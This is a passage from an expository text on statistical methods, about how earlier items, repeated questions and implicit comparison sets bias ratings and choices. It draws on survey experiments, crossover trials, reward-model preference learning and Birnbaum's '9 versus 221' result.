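| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Y scores higher than X on first judgments, 5 to 4. Suppose every session also includes one weak and one strong companion, in random order. X is then equally likely to come first, immediately after the weak item, or immediately after the strong one, so it averages (4 + 8 + 3)/3 = 5. Y averages (5 + 5 + 4)/3, or about 4.67, so X now scores higher.

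With one weak and three strong companions, X follows a strong item three times in five. It averages (4 + 8 + 3 + 3 + 3)/5 = 4.2, while Y averages (5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 4)/5 = 4.4. Y is ahead again, although the same raters would score X and Y as before in any given position.

The session length and the order rule can change the winner too:

| Design | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| No companions | 4 | 5 |
| One companion, equally likely to be weak or strong, random order | 4.75 | 4.75 |
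| One weak and one strong companion, random order | 5 | 4.67 |
| One weak and one strong companion, weak one always last | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| One weak and three strong companions, random order | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The second and third designs use the same two companions in equal proportions. They differ only in that each rater sees one companion in the second design and both in the third, and this turns a tie into a win for X. In the fourth design, no rater sees X straight after the weak item, which is the only position in which X does well.

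More generally, with *w* weak and *s* strong companions in random order, X wins exactly when 3*w* is greater than *s* + 1. A researcher who adds strong items to make a study more thorough could reverse its conclusion without noticing.

X's average of 5 would also be wrong as a prediction of any one rater's score, because raters give X 4, 8 or 3. Like a wheat variety's average yield, the average can still be useful. It is a good forecast of X's average in another study with the same mix of companions, but not in one with three strong companions.

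A researcher who has recorded which item came before each rating doesn't need to run the second study. She can estimate the scores of 4, 8 and 3 separately and weight them by one fifth, one fifth and three fifths, which gives 4.2. This works because the example assumes only the preceding item matters. If the whole sequence matters, some sequences in the new study may never have occurred in the old one.

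### An election experiment with a different pool

Conjoint experiments in political science have the same problem. In these experiments, people choose between invented profiles that vary in many characteristics at once, and researchers estimate the effect of one characteristic by averaging over the others. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging over earlier items.

de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged 10 pairs of political candidates. The candidates varied in 13 characteristics, including gender, party and position on abortion, and every option for each characteristic was equally likely. Among candidates for Congress, being a woman lowered the chance of winning a respondent's vote by only 0.09 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.71 points lower to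 1.48 points higher.

Drawing the characteristics this way produced many candidates unlike real politicians. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble members of the 115th Congress, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats. They attribute the original null result to the unrealistic profiles. But they also estimated the effect separately for each party, and averaging opposite effects across the two parties could by itself have produced the null result.

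For presidential candidates, the realistic weights made little difference because the effect of gender hardly depended on a candidate's other characteristics.

de la Cuesta and colleagues also reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of the conjoint studies, all options were equally likely, and fewer than 4% of the studies gave a theoretical reason for the distribution they used. Equal weights may look neutral, but they are as much a choice as any others.

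### Cycles from consistent rankings

Averaging can cause a different problem when raters choose between items instead of scoring them. Suppose that a rater's history can put her in one of three equally common states. In each state she has a consistent ranking of three plans:

| Her ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

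Over many sessions, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Her preferences seem circular, although they are never circular in any one state.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. A standard model that gives each plan one score would score all three equally. It would therefore predict an even split for every pair, but each pair splits two to one.

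One-time raters produce the same majorities when a third of the population holds each of these rankings. In voting theory this is the Condorcet paradox, which *Extracting preference relations from data* describes as one of the central difficulties in testing whether preferences are consistent.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. In any consistent ranking that puts A above B and B above C, A is also above C. Write *P*(AB) for the share of choices in which A beats B. If a person only ever moves between consistent rankings, then:

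*P*(AB) + *P*(BC) − *P*(AC) ≤ 1

To see why, we can count 1 for each statement that is true of a single ranking and 0 for each that is false. The left side can reach 2 only if A is above B, B is above C, and A is not above C, which is impossible. It is therefore at most 1 for every ranking, and so is its average. In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. If all three majorities were larger than two thirds, shifts between consistent rankings couldn't explain them.

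This condition does not imply consistent majorities, nor do consistent majorities imply it, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out. The rater in the example satisfies the inequality but has circular majorities. A rater who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, would have consistent majorities but violate the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

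In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) applied this test to 43 people, using statistical methods from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Thirteen participants had damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in valuing things, 10 had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 were healthy. Each participant chose between two items at a time, drawn from five artworks, five chocolate bar brands and five gambles, and saw each pair 15 times.

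In 124 of the 129 tests, one for each person and category, the choices showed no significant violation of the inequalities. The inequalities are demanding, since only about 5% of the possible combinations of choice shares satisfy them. On another set of pairs that participants saw only once, about 10% of choices by people with the first kind of damage formed cycles, compared with 6% for healthy people. Yet nobody with that damage violated the inequalities in any category. Yu and colleagues conclude that these people's preferences were less stable than other people's but no less consistent.

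The study didn't manipulate what participants saw before each choice, so it can't show that history caused the shifts. Passing the test also doesn't prove that every underlying ranking is consistent, because a mixture of opposite circular preferences can produce the same shares, as it can with one-time raters.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that cycles like this can arise when a single test mixes different motivations, but that researchers have found relatively few in data from people and animals. A researcher who finds no cycle can't assume that history had no effect, because many mixtures of rankings produce consistent majorities.

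### Average choices and average scores

Choices and ratings can favour different items even when there are only two items, so no cycle is possible. Suppose raters choose directly between X and Y, either at the start of a session or just after a weak or strong companion, and the scores in the earlier table still describe how much they like each item.

A logistic choice model turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If X's score exceeds Y's by *u*, the chance of choosing X is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)). This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as X's lead grows.

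| History | X's lead over Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | −1 | 26.9% |
| After a weak item | 3 | 95.3% |
| After a strong item | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average | 0.33 | 49.7% |

A lead of 0.33 in a single history would give X a 58% chance. Averaging the three probabilities gives 49.7%, which corresponds to a tiny lead for Y in the model. It matters whether the researcher averages before or after converting scores to probabilities, because the curve flattens out. X's large lead after a weak item can't raise its chance in that history above 100%, but it counts in full when the researcher averages scores. Fechner noticed the same effect when he averaged percentages from his lifted weights.

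If raters always chose the item they liked better, the disagreement would be larger. Raters would choose Y in two of the three histories, so Y would get two thirds of the choices even though X has the higher average score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem for systems that learn from human comparisons, such as the reward models used to train chatbots. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the model. One of their examples is the date of the comparison. What the rater judged earlier in the session would also count if nobody recorded it.

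If data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often, a logistic model with one score per item provably ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an item beats the others. Ordinary regression on ratings would instead recover the average score. Borda counts typically give less weight to extreme opinions, which is why X's big lead after a weak item counts for less.

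A better analysis can't always recover the average score from comparisons. Suppose raters always choose the item they like better, and X's score after a weak item is 5.5 instead of 8. X still beats Y there, so every choice stays the same. But X's average falls from 5 to about 4.17, which is below Y's 4.67. No one can therefore tell from the choices alone which item has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

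Borda counts also make the scores depend on the item pool again, even when the added items don't affect how raters judge the others. Suppose that 60% of histories lead to the ranking X, Y, Z and 40% to the ranking Y, Z, X. If the study includes only X and Y, X wins 60% of the comparisons. If it also includes Z, X beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted scores now put Y above X, although raters still choose X over Y 60% of the time.

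### When the average matches first judgments

An item's average rating equals its average first judgment if history has no effect on it. The two can also agree because the effects cancel. An item that scores 5 when seen first, 6 after a weak item and 4 after a strong one averages 5 with one companion of each kind. With one weak and three strong companions, it averages 4.6. This kind of agreement depends on the other items in the pool, so a researcher can't count on it in the next study.

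The difference between two items' averages can be correct even when both averages are wrong. If a given history adds the same amount to whichever item comes next, and both items have the same mix of histories, both averages shift by the same amount. The two-condition case with *d* equal to zero is similar because the average carryover is the same for both items. When items share a session, as in a Williams square, their histories can't match exactly because no item comes before itself.

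The ranking can stay the same even when the differences between scores change. Suppose tired raters move every score halfway towards 5. Two items that would otherwise get 8 and 6 then get 6.5 and 5.5. If half the ratings come from tired raters, the averages are 7.25 and 5.75, so the gap falls from 2 points to 1.5 but the first item still ranks higher. More generally, an item that scores higher than another in every history also has the higher average if both are averaged over the same mix of histories.

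Comparisons need a somewhat different condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a logistic model recovers the ranking by average score if hidden context shifts each item's score independently, the shifts follow the same distribution for every item, and a mild technical requirement holds. X and Y don't meet this condition, because a weak companion affects their scores very differently. Neither item wins in every history, so their ranking by average rating depends on which histories the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets.

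## Whether carryover differs between orders, and whether data can show it

When raters judge two items in both orders, pooling their answers gives the difference between first judgments plus half the carryover gap, which is the difference in carryover between the two orders. If the gap is usually tiny, it hardly matters. In survey experiments, repeated questions shrink the measured effect by about a fifth on average. A researcher usually can't determine the gap in her own study from her data.

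### Repeated questions in survey experiments

In most survey experiments, each person sees one version of a text and answers once. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested two alternatives. In a pre-post design, people answer a question, see one of the versions, and answer again. In a within-subject design, they answer after each version. Many researchers had avoided both designs, partly because they feared people would stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Across their six studies, repeated questions tended to give the same results as single answers, but with much more precision.

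Liu and Zhang note that, within four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies cited this paper to justify asking people more than once, and 33 of them used a within-subject design. Yet only one of the paper's six studies, the survey about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", had tested that design. The six studies could also have missed a modest difference.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a far larger test. They repeated six published experiments with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels: AmeriSpeak, which recruits people by random sampling, and Prolific and Lucid, which people join by choice. Everyone took part in all six experiments, answering once in two chosen at random and twice in the other four.

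Repeated questions gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On average the effect shrank by 20%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. The table covers the three within-subject experiments. Each cell shows how many more points out of 100 people gave the first option than the second, first for those who answered once and then for those who answered about both:

| Options | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
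|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 20.2, 15.9 | 16.5, 11.0 | 16.9, 13.5 |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 9.5, 7.9 | 9.4, 5.3 | 9.4, 7.9 |
| Opioid clinic two miles away or a quarter of a mile away | 11.3, 10.1 | 7.1, 12.6 | 4.7, 5.0 |

The clinic experiment on Prolific went strongly the other way. Distance may matter more to people once they have considered two distances, just as the number of entries mattered more to students who saw both of Hsee's dictionaries. But the same experiment showed little change in the other two samples, so the Prolific result may be partly due to chance. For within-subject experiments alone, the average shrinkage was 14.9%, which was not statistically significant. Leaving out the Prolific clinic result raises the average to 22.7%, though a surprising result is not in itself a reason to drop a sample.

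When the two orders are equally common, the pooled effect is the average of the effects in first and second answers. So if the pooled effect is 20% smaller than the effect in first answers, the effect in second answers is 40% smaller. The carryover gap is then 40% of the effect in first answers, in the opposite direction. The gap was even larger in the "welfare" experiment. When Liu and Zhang compared the two rounds directly, the effect was 11.9 points smaller in second answers, averaged over the three samples.

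The other three experiments used a pre-post design, in which everyone answers the same question before being randomly assigned something to read. Jordan and colleagues found that effects in these experiments shrank by 21%, which couldn't have happened if the first question had shifted both groups equally. This counts against Liu and Zhang's suggestion that the design is easier to defend because the first question may affect both groups by the same average amount.

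The people who answered once had already answered questions on at least four other topics before they reached a single-answer experiment, so they weren't one-time raters. The 20% therefore measures the influence of an earlier question on the same topic and excludes any influence the rest of the survey had on everyone.

### When a biased estimate is closer to the truth

Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most survey experiments. Their reason is that an estimate can miss the true value in two ways, through bias and through chance, and repeated questions reduced the chance error by about half. The two combine as follows:

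(typical error)² = (bias)² + (standard error)²

Suppose that the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and that repeated questions shrink it by 20%, which is a bias of 0.04. With 400 people, the standard error is about 0.1 for single answers and 0.05 for repeated ones. The typical errors at three sample sizes are then:

| People | Single answers | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
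| 1,600 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 40,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Only the chance error shrinks as the sample grows, so under these assumptions repeated questions give the better estimate only up to about 1,900 people. Jordan and colleagues simulated the same case and found that the average size of the error was about equal for the two designs at 1,600 people. With 400 people, the single-answer design detected the effect in 52% of simulated studies and the repeated design in 89%.

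This calculation depends on how much the effect shrinks, which a researcher doesn't know in advance. If repeated questions shrank it by 40%, the typical error with 400 people would be 0.094, hardly better than 0.100. Across the 18 comparisons, the change ranged from a 56% reduction to a 77% increase, although much of that spread could be chance.

The purpose of the estimate also matters. Someone who only wants to know which of two plans people prefer can tolerate an estimate that is a fifth too small, because it still has the right sign. The error matters more to someone who wants to know how much better one plan is. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, make a similar point about medical trials in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. When carryover makes a treatment look less effective than it is, a one-sided test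 for benefit becomes less likely to detect a real benefit, but no more likely to find a false one.

Jordan and colleagues would still collect only one answer per person in large studies of strong effects where the exact size matters. They would also be cautious about repeating questions on very sensitive topics, which their experiments didn't cover, because repetition might increase the pressure to give an acceptable answer. The later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, has the same main finding, but its recommendation covers "many" applications instead of most.

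### Testing for a gap

An average over 18 survey experiments is weak evidence about the gap between, say, two plans that an overseer has to rate. The obvious remedy is to test for a gap in the study itself by checking whether the effect differs between first and second answers.

The same test has another form, which makes its weakness easier to see. Add up each rater's two ratings. In the notation of the two-condition case, the average totals are:

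A first: *a* + *b* + *p* + *c*(A→B)

B first: *b* + *a* + *p* + *c*(B→A)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *c*(B→A) − *c*(A→B), the carryover gap *d*. So the test compares the totals of two different groups of people.

Comparing raters' totals between the two order groups brings back the noise that a within-subject design is meant to remove. Suppose a lenient rater gives A a 7 and B a 6, while a strict one gives them 4 and 3. Both rate A one point higher, so their leniency doesn't affect the pooled comparison of A and B. But their totals are 13 and 7, so if chance puts a few more lenient raters in one group, the resulting gap between the groups looks just like carryover.

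In the "welfare" survey by Clifford and colleagues, Liu and Zhang found that a difference in carryover between the two orders would have to be 1.71 times as large as a treatment effect to be as likely to be detected. With 453 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points on its three-point scale using first answers alone. For the same chance, the difference in carryover would have to be 0.34 points, which is larger than the whole effect of the wording.

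The estimated gap in that survey was only 0.02 points, but its standard error was about 0.12. The 95% interval therefore runs from a gap of 0.21 points that strengthens the effect in second answers to a gap of 0.26 points that weakens it. A 0.26-point gap would leave almost no effect in second answers. It is accurate to report "no significant carryover" here, but a reader could easily take that to mean there was no carryover.

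Liu and Zhang also subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had been asked about "welfare" first, to see whether the test would detect the change. This cut the pooled effect from 0.278 points to about 0.178, but the test result was still not significant.

Detecting the gap reliably would take many more people. With the variances in this survey, detecting a gap 40% as large as the treatment effect takes about 18 times as many people as detecting the effect itself from first answers. Liu and Zhang prove that the carryover test has less power than the test of the effect from first answers if the gap is no larger than the effect and people's two answers are positively correlated. The correlation was positive for 29 of the 30 outcomes they could check. A researcher with enough data for a trustworthy carryover test would therefore already have enough to use first answers alone.

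The first condition is less certain to hold. It suits survey questions, where carryover is probably a weaker form of the original effect. It fails in the earlier example of two equally good items, one of which made the next item look worse, because carryover differed between the orders even though there was no effect. A test might detect such a difference, but it would still need a large sample to detect a small one.

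### Letting the test choose the analysis

For many years, statisticians analysing medical crossover trials used the test to decide whether to use data from the second period. The method goes back to a 1965 paper by Grizzle. The analyst first tests for a carryover gap. If the gap isn't significant, she pools both periods; otherwise, she discards the second and analyses the first as an ordinary between-subjects trial. Either way, she reports the usual 95% interval, as if she had planned that analysis from the start.

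Freeman showed in 1989 that these intervals contain the true effect less often than they should. In one of his cases, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 8.5% when carryover was the same in both orders, and just over 50% at the worst difference in carryover. He concluded that the procedure was too misleading to use.

Testing for a difference in carryover between orders can cause trouble when it misses a real difference, but also when there is none. Suppose the true effect is 1 in both rounds, but by luck the estimate is 1.8 in the first round and 1.0 in the second. The large difference between rounds is mistaken for carryover, so the analyst discards the accurate second-round estimate and reports 1.8. A false alarm is most likely when the first-round estimate is unusually far from the truth, and the analyst then relies on that estimate.

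Freeman assumed normally distributed outcomes with equal variances and equally common orders. Liu and Zhang extend his result to cases without these assumptions and apply it to the "welfare" survey. If carryover did not differ between orders, the reported 95% interval would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the 5% of studies in which the carryover test falsely detects a difference. In those studies, the interval contains the true effect less than half the time.

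With a gap of 0.19 points, coverage falls to 43.3%. The test would miss a gap of this size about two times in three, and the analyst would then pool the data. The pooled estimate would be off by 0.095 points, nearly three times its standard error.

A larger sample makes this worse at first. Liu and Zhang calculated coverage using the 11.9-point gap from the experiment by Jordan and colleagues. As the number of people grows, coverage drops to about 37%, because the pooled interval narrows around the wrong value. It then climbs back to 95%, because the test detects the gap nearly every time and the analyst uses only first answers. At the actual average sample size of 2,879, the procedure would discard the second answers in more than 99% of studies.

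An analyst who is sure that the gap is zero has no reason to use the two-step procedure and should simply pool. Liu and Zhang prove that, with no gap, the procedure's interval falls short of its stated coverage exactly when pooling is more precise than using first answers alone, so the test does harm in just those studies where pooling is worthwhile.

### How large a gap would change the conclusion

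Liu and Zhang recommend asking a different question, namely how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result. Let *m* be the pooled estimate and *s* its standard error. If the gap were *d*, the corrected estimate would be *m* − *d*/2. For a positive *m*, this stops being significant at the 5% level when it falls to 1.96*s*. Solving for *d* and dividing by *m* gives the threshold:

smallest gap that matters ÷ pooled estimate = 2 × (1 − 1.96*s*/*m*)

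The ratio *m*/*s* is the estimate's t-statistic. Suppose raters score A higher than B by 0.6 points on average, with a standard error of 0.1, so the t-statistic is 6. The threshold is then 2 × (1 − 1.96/6), or about 1.35. The gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimate, or 0.81 points, before the result lost significance. Subtracting half of that gap, about 0.40, would leave a corrected estimate of 0.20, about the smallest that would still be significant.

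A gap of exactly twice the estimate would mean there was no effect on first judgments, so the threshold can't exceed twice the estimate, however precise the study is. The threshold is close to zero for a barely significant result and 0.43 times the estimate at a t-statistic of 2.5.

In the earlier example, the effect on first judgments and the gap were both 1, and the pooled estimate was 1.5. The standard error in the larger study was 0.1, which gives a threshold of 1.74 times the estimate. The true gap is only 0.67 times the estimate, so the researcher can rely on the conclusion that raters prefer A when they see each plan first, even though her estimate of how much they prefer it is 50% too high.

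To find out what gaps are realistic, Liu and Zhang went back to the 33 within-subject papers that had cited Clifford and colleagues. Only eight had the design and data needed to estimate a gap, and six of those had a significant pooled effect. To those six, they added the original "welfare" survey and the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, for a total of eight papers. The estimated gap, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.352 times the pooled estimate, and the threshold averaged 1.168.

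In five of the eight papers, the gap made the pooled estimate too small, so correcting for it would strengthen the finding. In the other three, the gaps were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.24 times the estimate, all below 0.81, the lowest threshold among these papers.

However, these ratios are estimated from the same noisy comparison as the carryover test. In a survey as precise as the one about "welfare", chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 0.3 even with no gap. The average of 0.352 may therefore exaggerate typical gaps, and a survey with a low ratio may still have a large gap. The review covers political surveys in which people compare wordings or read short messages, so it gives little guidance about raters who learn something from one item that changes how they see the next.

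For such raters, a researcher has to argue from what she knows about the items. If plan C exposes a shortcut that plan A uses, she should expect a lower score for A after C but has no reason to expect an equal drop for C after A. Pooling is easier to justify for two wordings of the same plan, because raters probably learn much the same thing from reading either one first. She can then use the sensitivity formula to calculate how wrong her assumption about carryover could be before the sign of her result came into doubt.

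### What a pause can remove

A researcher can also try to reduce the gap by leaving time between judgments, which doctors call a washout period. In a drug trial, they can work out how long the first drug stays in the body and wait that long before giving the second. Ho and Min advise other researchers to choose the length of the wait in a similar way, for example from what psychologists know about how quickly people adapt.

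As Greenwald pointed out, a pause helps only with influences that fade. A rater who is tired, or irritated by a bad plan, will probably have recovered by the next morning. But the first treatment may also have changed the person in a way that lasts. Shi and Ye describe one form of lasting change, behavioural carryover, in which a treatment alters what participants do and so affects later results. A patient who feels well enough on a drug to take up running may still be running after the drug has left her body. Shi and Ye consider this kind of carryover hard to remove with a washout period.

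Carryover in judgments also has a part that fades and a part that lasts. Suppose a carryover gap is 1 point, with 0.6 points due to mood and 0.4 due to something the raters have learned. If the mood part halves every hour, the gap is 0.475 points after three hours. After a week it is still 0.4, and waiting longer won't reduce it unless the raters forget what they learned.

Short gaps within a survey don't seem to help even with the part that fades. Jordan and colleagues varied how much other material separated the two questions, from none to about 20 short items. They expected more separation to reduce the bias, but each extra item instead made the effect about 1.4% smaller. They consider this too small to matter and warn that the items in between included other experiments, which may have had their own effects. Most people finished the survey in five to ten minutes, so we can't infer from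 this what pauses of days or weeks would do.

Many people had forgotten their first answer even within those few minutes. In the pre-post experiments, about 30% of answers changed between the two questions. When the people whose answers had changed were asked whether their view had changed, only 39% described the change correctly. Half said their view was about the same, and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction.

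The shrinkage averaged 54% among people who described their answers correctly and 2% among the rest. This would be expected if people who remember their first answer try to stay close to it, and Jordan and colleagues take it as a tentative reason to put unrelated questions between the two answers. But the same pattern could also arise if memory played no part. People whom the message persuaded were more likely to change their answers, and people who changed their answers were more likely to describe the change wrongly. Sorting people by accuracy therefore moves some of the persuaded into the inaccurate group, which would make the effect look smaller in the accurate group.

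Raters may forget an answer but still remember what the question brought to mind. For example, a rater may have no idea what score she gave plan C last month and still look for the shortcut she learned to notice while rating it. Ho and Min suggest measuring any relevant changes in people before the second treatment and adjusting for them. With patients, that could mean asking how much they now exercise. This is harder with raters, because asking whether they have noticed the shortcut would point it out to those who hadn't.

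## Whether a first judgment is free of context

A pause can't undo what raters have learned from earlier items, but researchers can avoid the problem by using only each rater's first judgment. Some treat first judgments as the standard for checking other results. In 1973 the psychologist E. C. Poulton advised against within-subject designs unless a between-subjects experiment backed them up. Greenwald replied that a between-subjects design also has a context, created by its single treatment.

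In Greenwald's example, people respond to a signal as fast as they can after a wait of 0, 200, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Someone who gets all four waits in random order has to guess when the signal will come, while someone who always waits 500 milliseconds learns to be ready at that moment. Both people's reaction times depend on what they have learned to expect.

This argument doesn't apply to one-time raters, because people need many trials to build up an expectation. Greenwald conceded that giving each person a single trial would avoid the effect, though he thought it impractical. He also noted that researchers may want to discard the first few trials, when people are still warming up.

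His other objections do apply to one-time raters. They may bring some context from experience outside the laboratory, and the best context for a study depends on where the researcher wants to apply the results. Newspaper readers see columns by many writers together, so a study of how a writer's credibility affects persuasion may be more realistic if each person reads both credible and less credible writers. Giving one patient several therapies for the same phobia would be much less realistic.

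### Nine and 221

In an experiment Birnbaum published in 1999, each person rated the size of one number, either 9 or 221, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). People who saw 9 gave it an average of 5.13, and those who saw 221 gave it an average of 3.10. Presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 was larger than 221. Carryover can't explain the result, because nobody had rated another number first.

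Birnbaum's explanation was that people judge a number against others it brings to mind. Nine may look large among single-digit numbers, while 221 looks small among three-digit ones.

Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, describes how a comparison set could produce such ratings. It treats a judgment as a compromise between an item's position in the range of the set and its rank in the set. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, write it in this form:

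judgment = *w* × *F* + (1 − *w*) × *R*

*R* is the item's distance from the lowest member of the set, divided by the distance from the lowest to the highest. *F* is (rank − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the size of the set and the lowest member has rank 1. The weight *w* is typically about 0.5. Both *R* and *F* run from 0 to 1, so the rating on a ten-point scale is 1 + 9 × judgment.

The table applies the formula to some invented comparison sets:

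| Number | Comparison set | *R* | *F* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 2, 5, 9, 10 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 8.4 |
| 221 | 100, 200, 221, 500, 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 1, 9, 100, 221, 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 221 | 1, 9, 100, 221, 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 5.4 |

With separate sets, 9 gets the higher rating. That can't happen with a shared set, because the larger of two numbers in the same set always has a higher *R* and a higher *F*. So if the theory is right, people can rate 9 above 221 only when they compare the two numbers with different things.

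The theory works well when the experimenter supplies the comparison set. Birnbaum and Rouvere showed people one of two lists of 22 salaries for the same job, both running from $40,000 to $52,000, and asked how happy they would be with each salary. In one list $46,000 was ninth from the bottom, and in the other it was 14th. The formula predicts ratings of 3.6 and 4.4 on their seven-point scale. People rated $46,000 significantly higher when it was 14th, although the average salary in that list was also slightly higher. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites further support from judgments of sweet drinks, tips and personalities.

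One-time raters don't get a list, so the researcher has to guess what they are comparing the item with. If she can choose these comparison sets freely, she can make the formula fit almost any pair of averages, including Birnbaum's.

### A confusing scale

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, proposed a simpler explanation for Birnbaum's result. His participants were using numbers to rate numbers, and the instructions said "where 1 = very very small". Some participants may have thought this meant that the number 1 is very small and the number 10 is very large. They would then rate 9 as a 9, but the misunderstanding couldn't raise the rating of 221 because 221 is off the scale.

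They tested this by changing the scale. In one experiment, 444 people rated 9 or 221, either on Birnbaum's scale or by moving a slider along a line with no numbers on it. In another, 396 people used either Birnbaum's scale or one from 1 to 1,000. The table shows the average ratings, with those on the longest scale divided by 100:

| Scale | 9 | 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.10 | 4.51 |
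| Slider without numbers | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.29 | 2.18 |

Birnbaum's result appeared both times on the scale he had used and reversed on the other two scales. On the ten-point scale in the first experiment, 54.5% of the people who saw 9 rated it exactly 9. Only 3.5% put the slider in the matching place. On the scale from 1 to 1,000, 57% of people rated 9 as 9 and 53% rated 221 as 221.

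An earlier study, *Factors affecting subjective estimates of magnitude* (McKelvie, 2001), had suggested the same. In it, 112 students rated both numbers, one after the other. They rated 9 higher than 221 only in first judgments on the numerical scale. On an unnumbered line, or after they had already rated the other number, they rated 9 about the same as 221 or lower.

These results are strong evidence against Birnbaum's explanation of his own experiment. If people were comparing 9 with single-digit numbers and 221 with three-digit ones, they should have done so with a slider too. Leong and colleagues can't rule out that some people did, but any such effect was too small to outweigh the real difference between the numbers.

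First judgments aren't free of context. Everyone who used the ten-point scale read the same instructions, yet the scale raised the ratings of one number but not the other. In *When and Why is 9 > 221?*, an earlier poster, Leong and colleagues concluded that people who aren't given a context construct one from the task.

### What survives of Birnbaum's warning

Leong and colleagues then looked for numbers that would make people think of different comparison sets even when using the slider. They had 346 people rate 9, 221 or 009. The leading zeros make 009 look like part of a series of three-digit numbers, and it averaged 1.94, while 9 averaged 2.43. This difference was fairly small (p = 0.024). Among 527 other people, −2 averaged 2.37 and 2 averaged 1.58, a much clearer difference. Anyone rating −2 has to think of negative numbers, and it isn't especially small compared with those.

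The −2 result could also come from the slider, which started in the middle, at 5.5. Some people may have left it near there because they didn't know how to rate a negative number. If a fifth of the group did so and the rest answered like the people who saw 2, the average would be about 2.4. Even then, the two groups would have understood the question differently, which is enough to make a comparison of their averages misleading.

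In *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, McKenzie and Sher gathered more direct evidence by asking people what they had in mind. They used a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. Earlier researchers had found that people rated this gamble as more attractive if they would lose 5 cents when they didn't win, even though this makes it strictly worse. McKenzie and Sher suggested that the small loss leads people to compare the gamble with others in which they could lose money.

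Three groups, 308 students in all, each rated a different version of the gamble from 1 to 20. The average rating was 8.1 when the other outcome was "win $0.00", 10.9 when it was "lose $0.05" and 14.1 when it was "lose $0.00". The first and last versions are the same gamble in different words.

In a later experiment, 129 students rated one of these two identical versions and then described a gamble they would rate very low and one they would rate very high. Of those who had read "lose $0.00", 86% included a possible loss in at least one example, compared with 49% of those who had read "win $0.00". The examples came after the rating, so the word "lose" may have influenced the examples separately from the ratings. Even so, this is some evidence that the two groups meant different things by a high or low rating.

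A rival explanation is Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, that a 5-cent loss makes it easier to see how good $9 is. McKenzie and Sher tested it by turning the $9 prize into a $9 loss. If the small loss makes $9 easier to evaluate, adding it should now make the gamble look worse. But adding the small loss raised the average rating from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to 10.

Comparison sets had less effect when people didn't have to interpret a vague scale. In one experiment, adding the 5-cent loss raised ratings from 8.5 to 11.4 on a 21-point scale, but the amount people would pay to play rose only from $2.90 to $3.25, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. The effects on choices between the gamble and a fixed sum were also weaker and less consistent than the effects on ratings.

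People may like two items equally and still give them different ratings. McKenzie and Sher cite research in which people judged women's heights against other women's and men's against other men's. A woman who is 5 feet 7 inches could then be rated "somewhat tall" and a man of the same height "somewhat short." Both ratings are reasonable, but a researcher who compared them would think the woman was taller.

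Asking for choices or prices instead of ratings may therefore help, though it isn't a complete solution. Hsee's students made dollar offers for the dinner sets, and among those who saw only one set, the students shown the larger set still offered less.

### What a one-time rater brings with her

A one-time rater hasn't judged any earlier items in the study, but her first judgment isn't free of context. Before making it, she has at least read the instructions and looked at the scale, and she has a lifetime of other experience to compare the item with.

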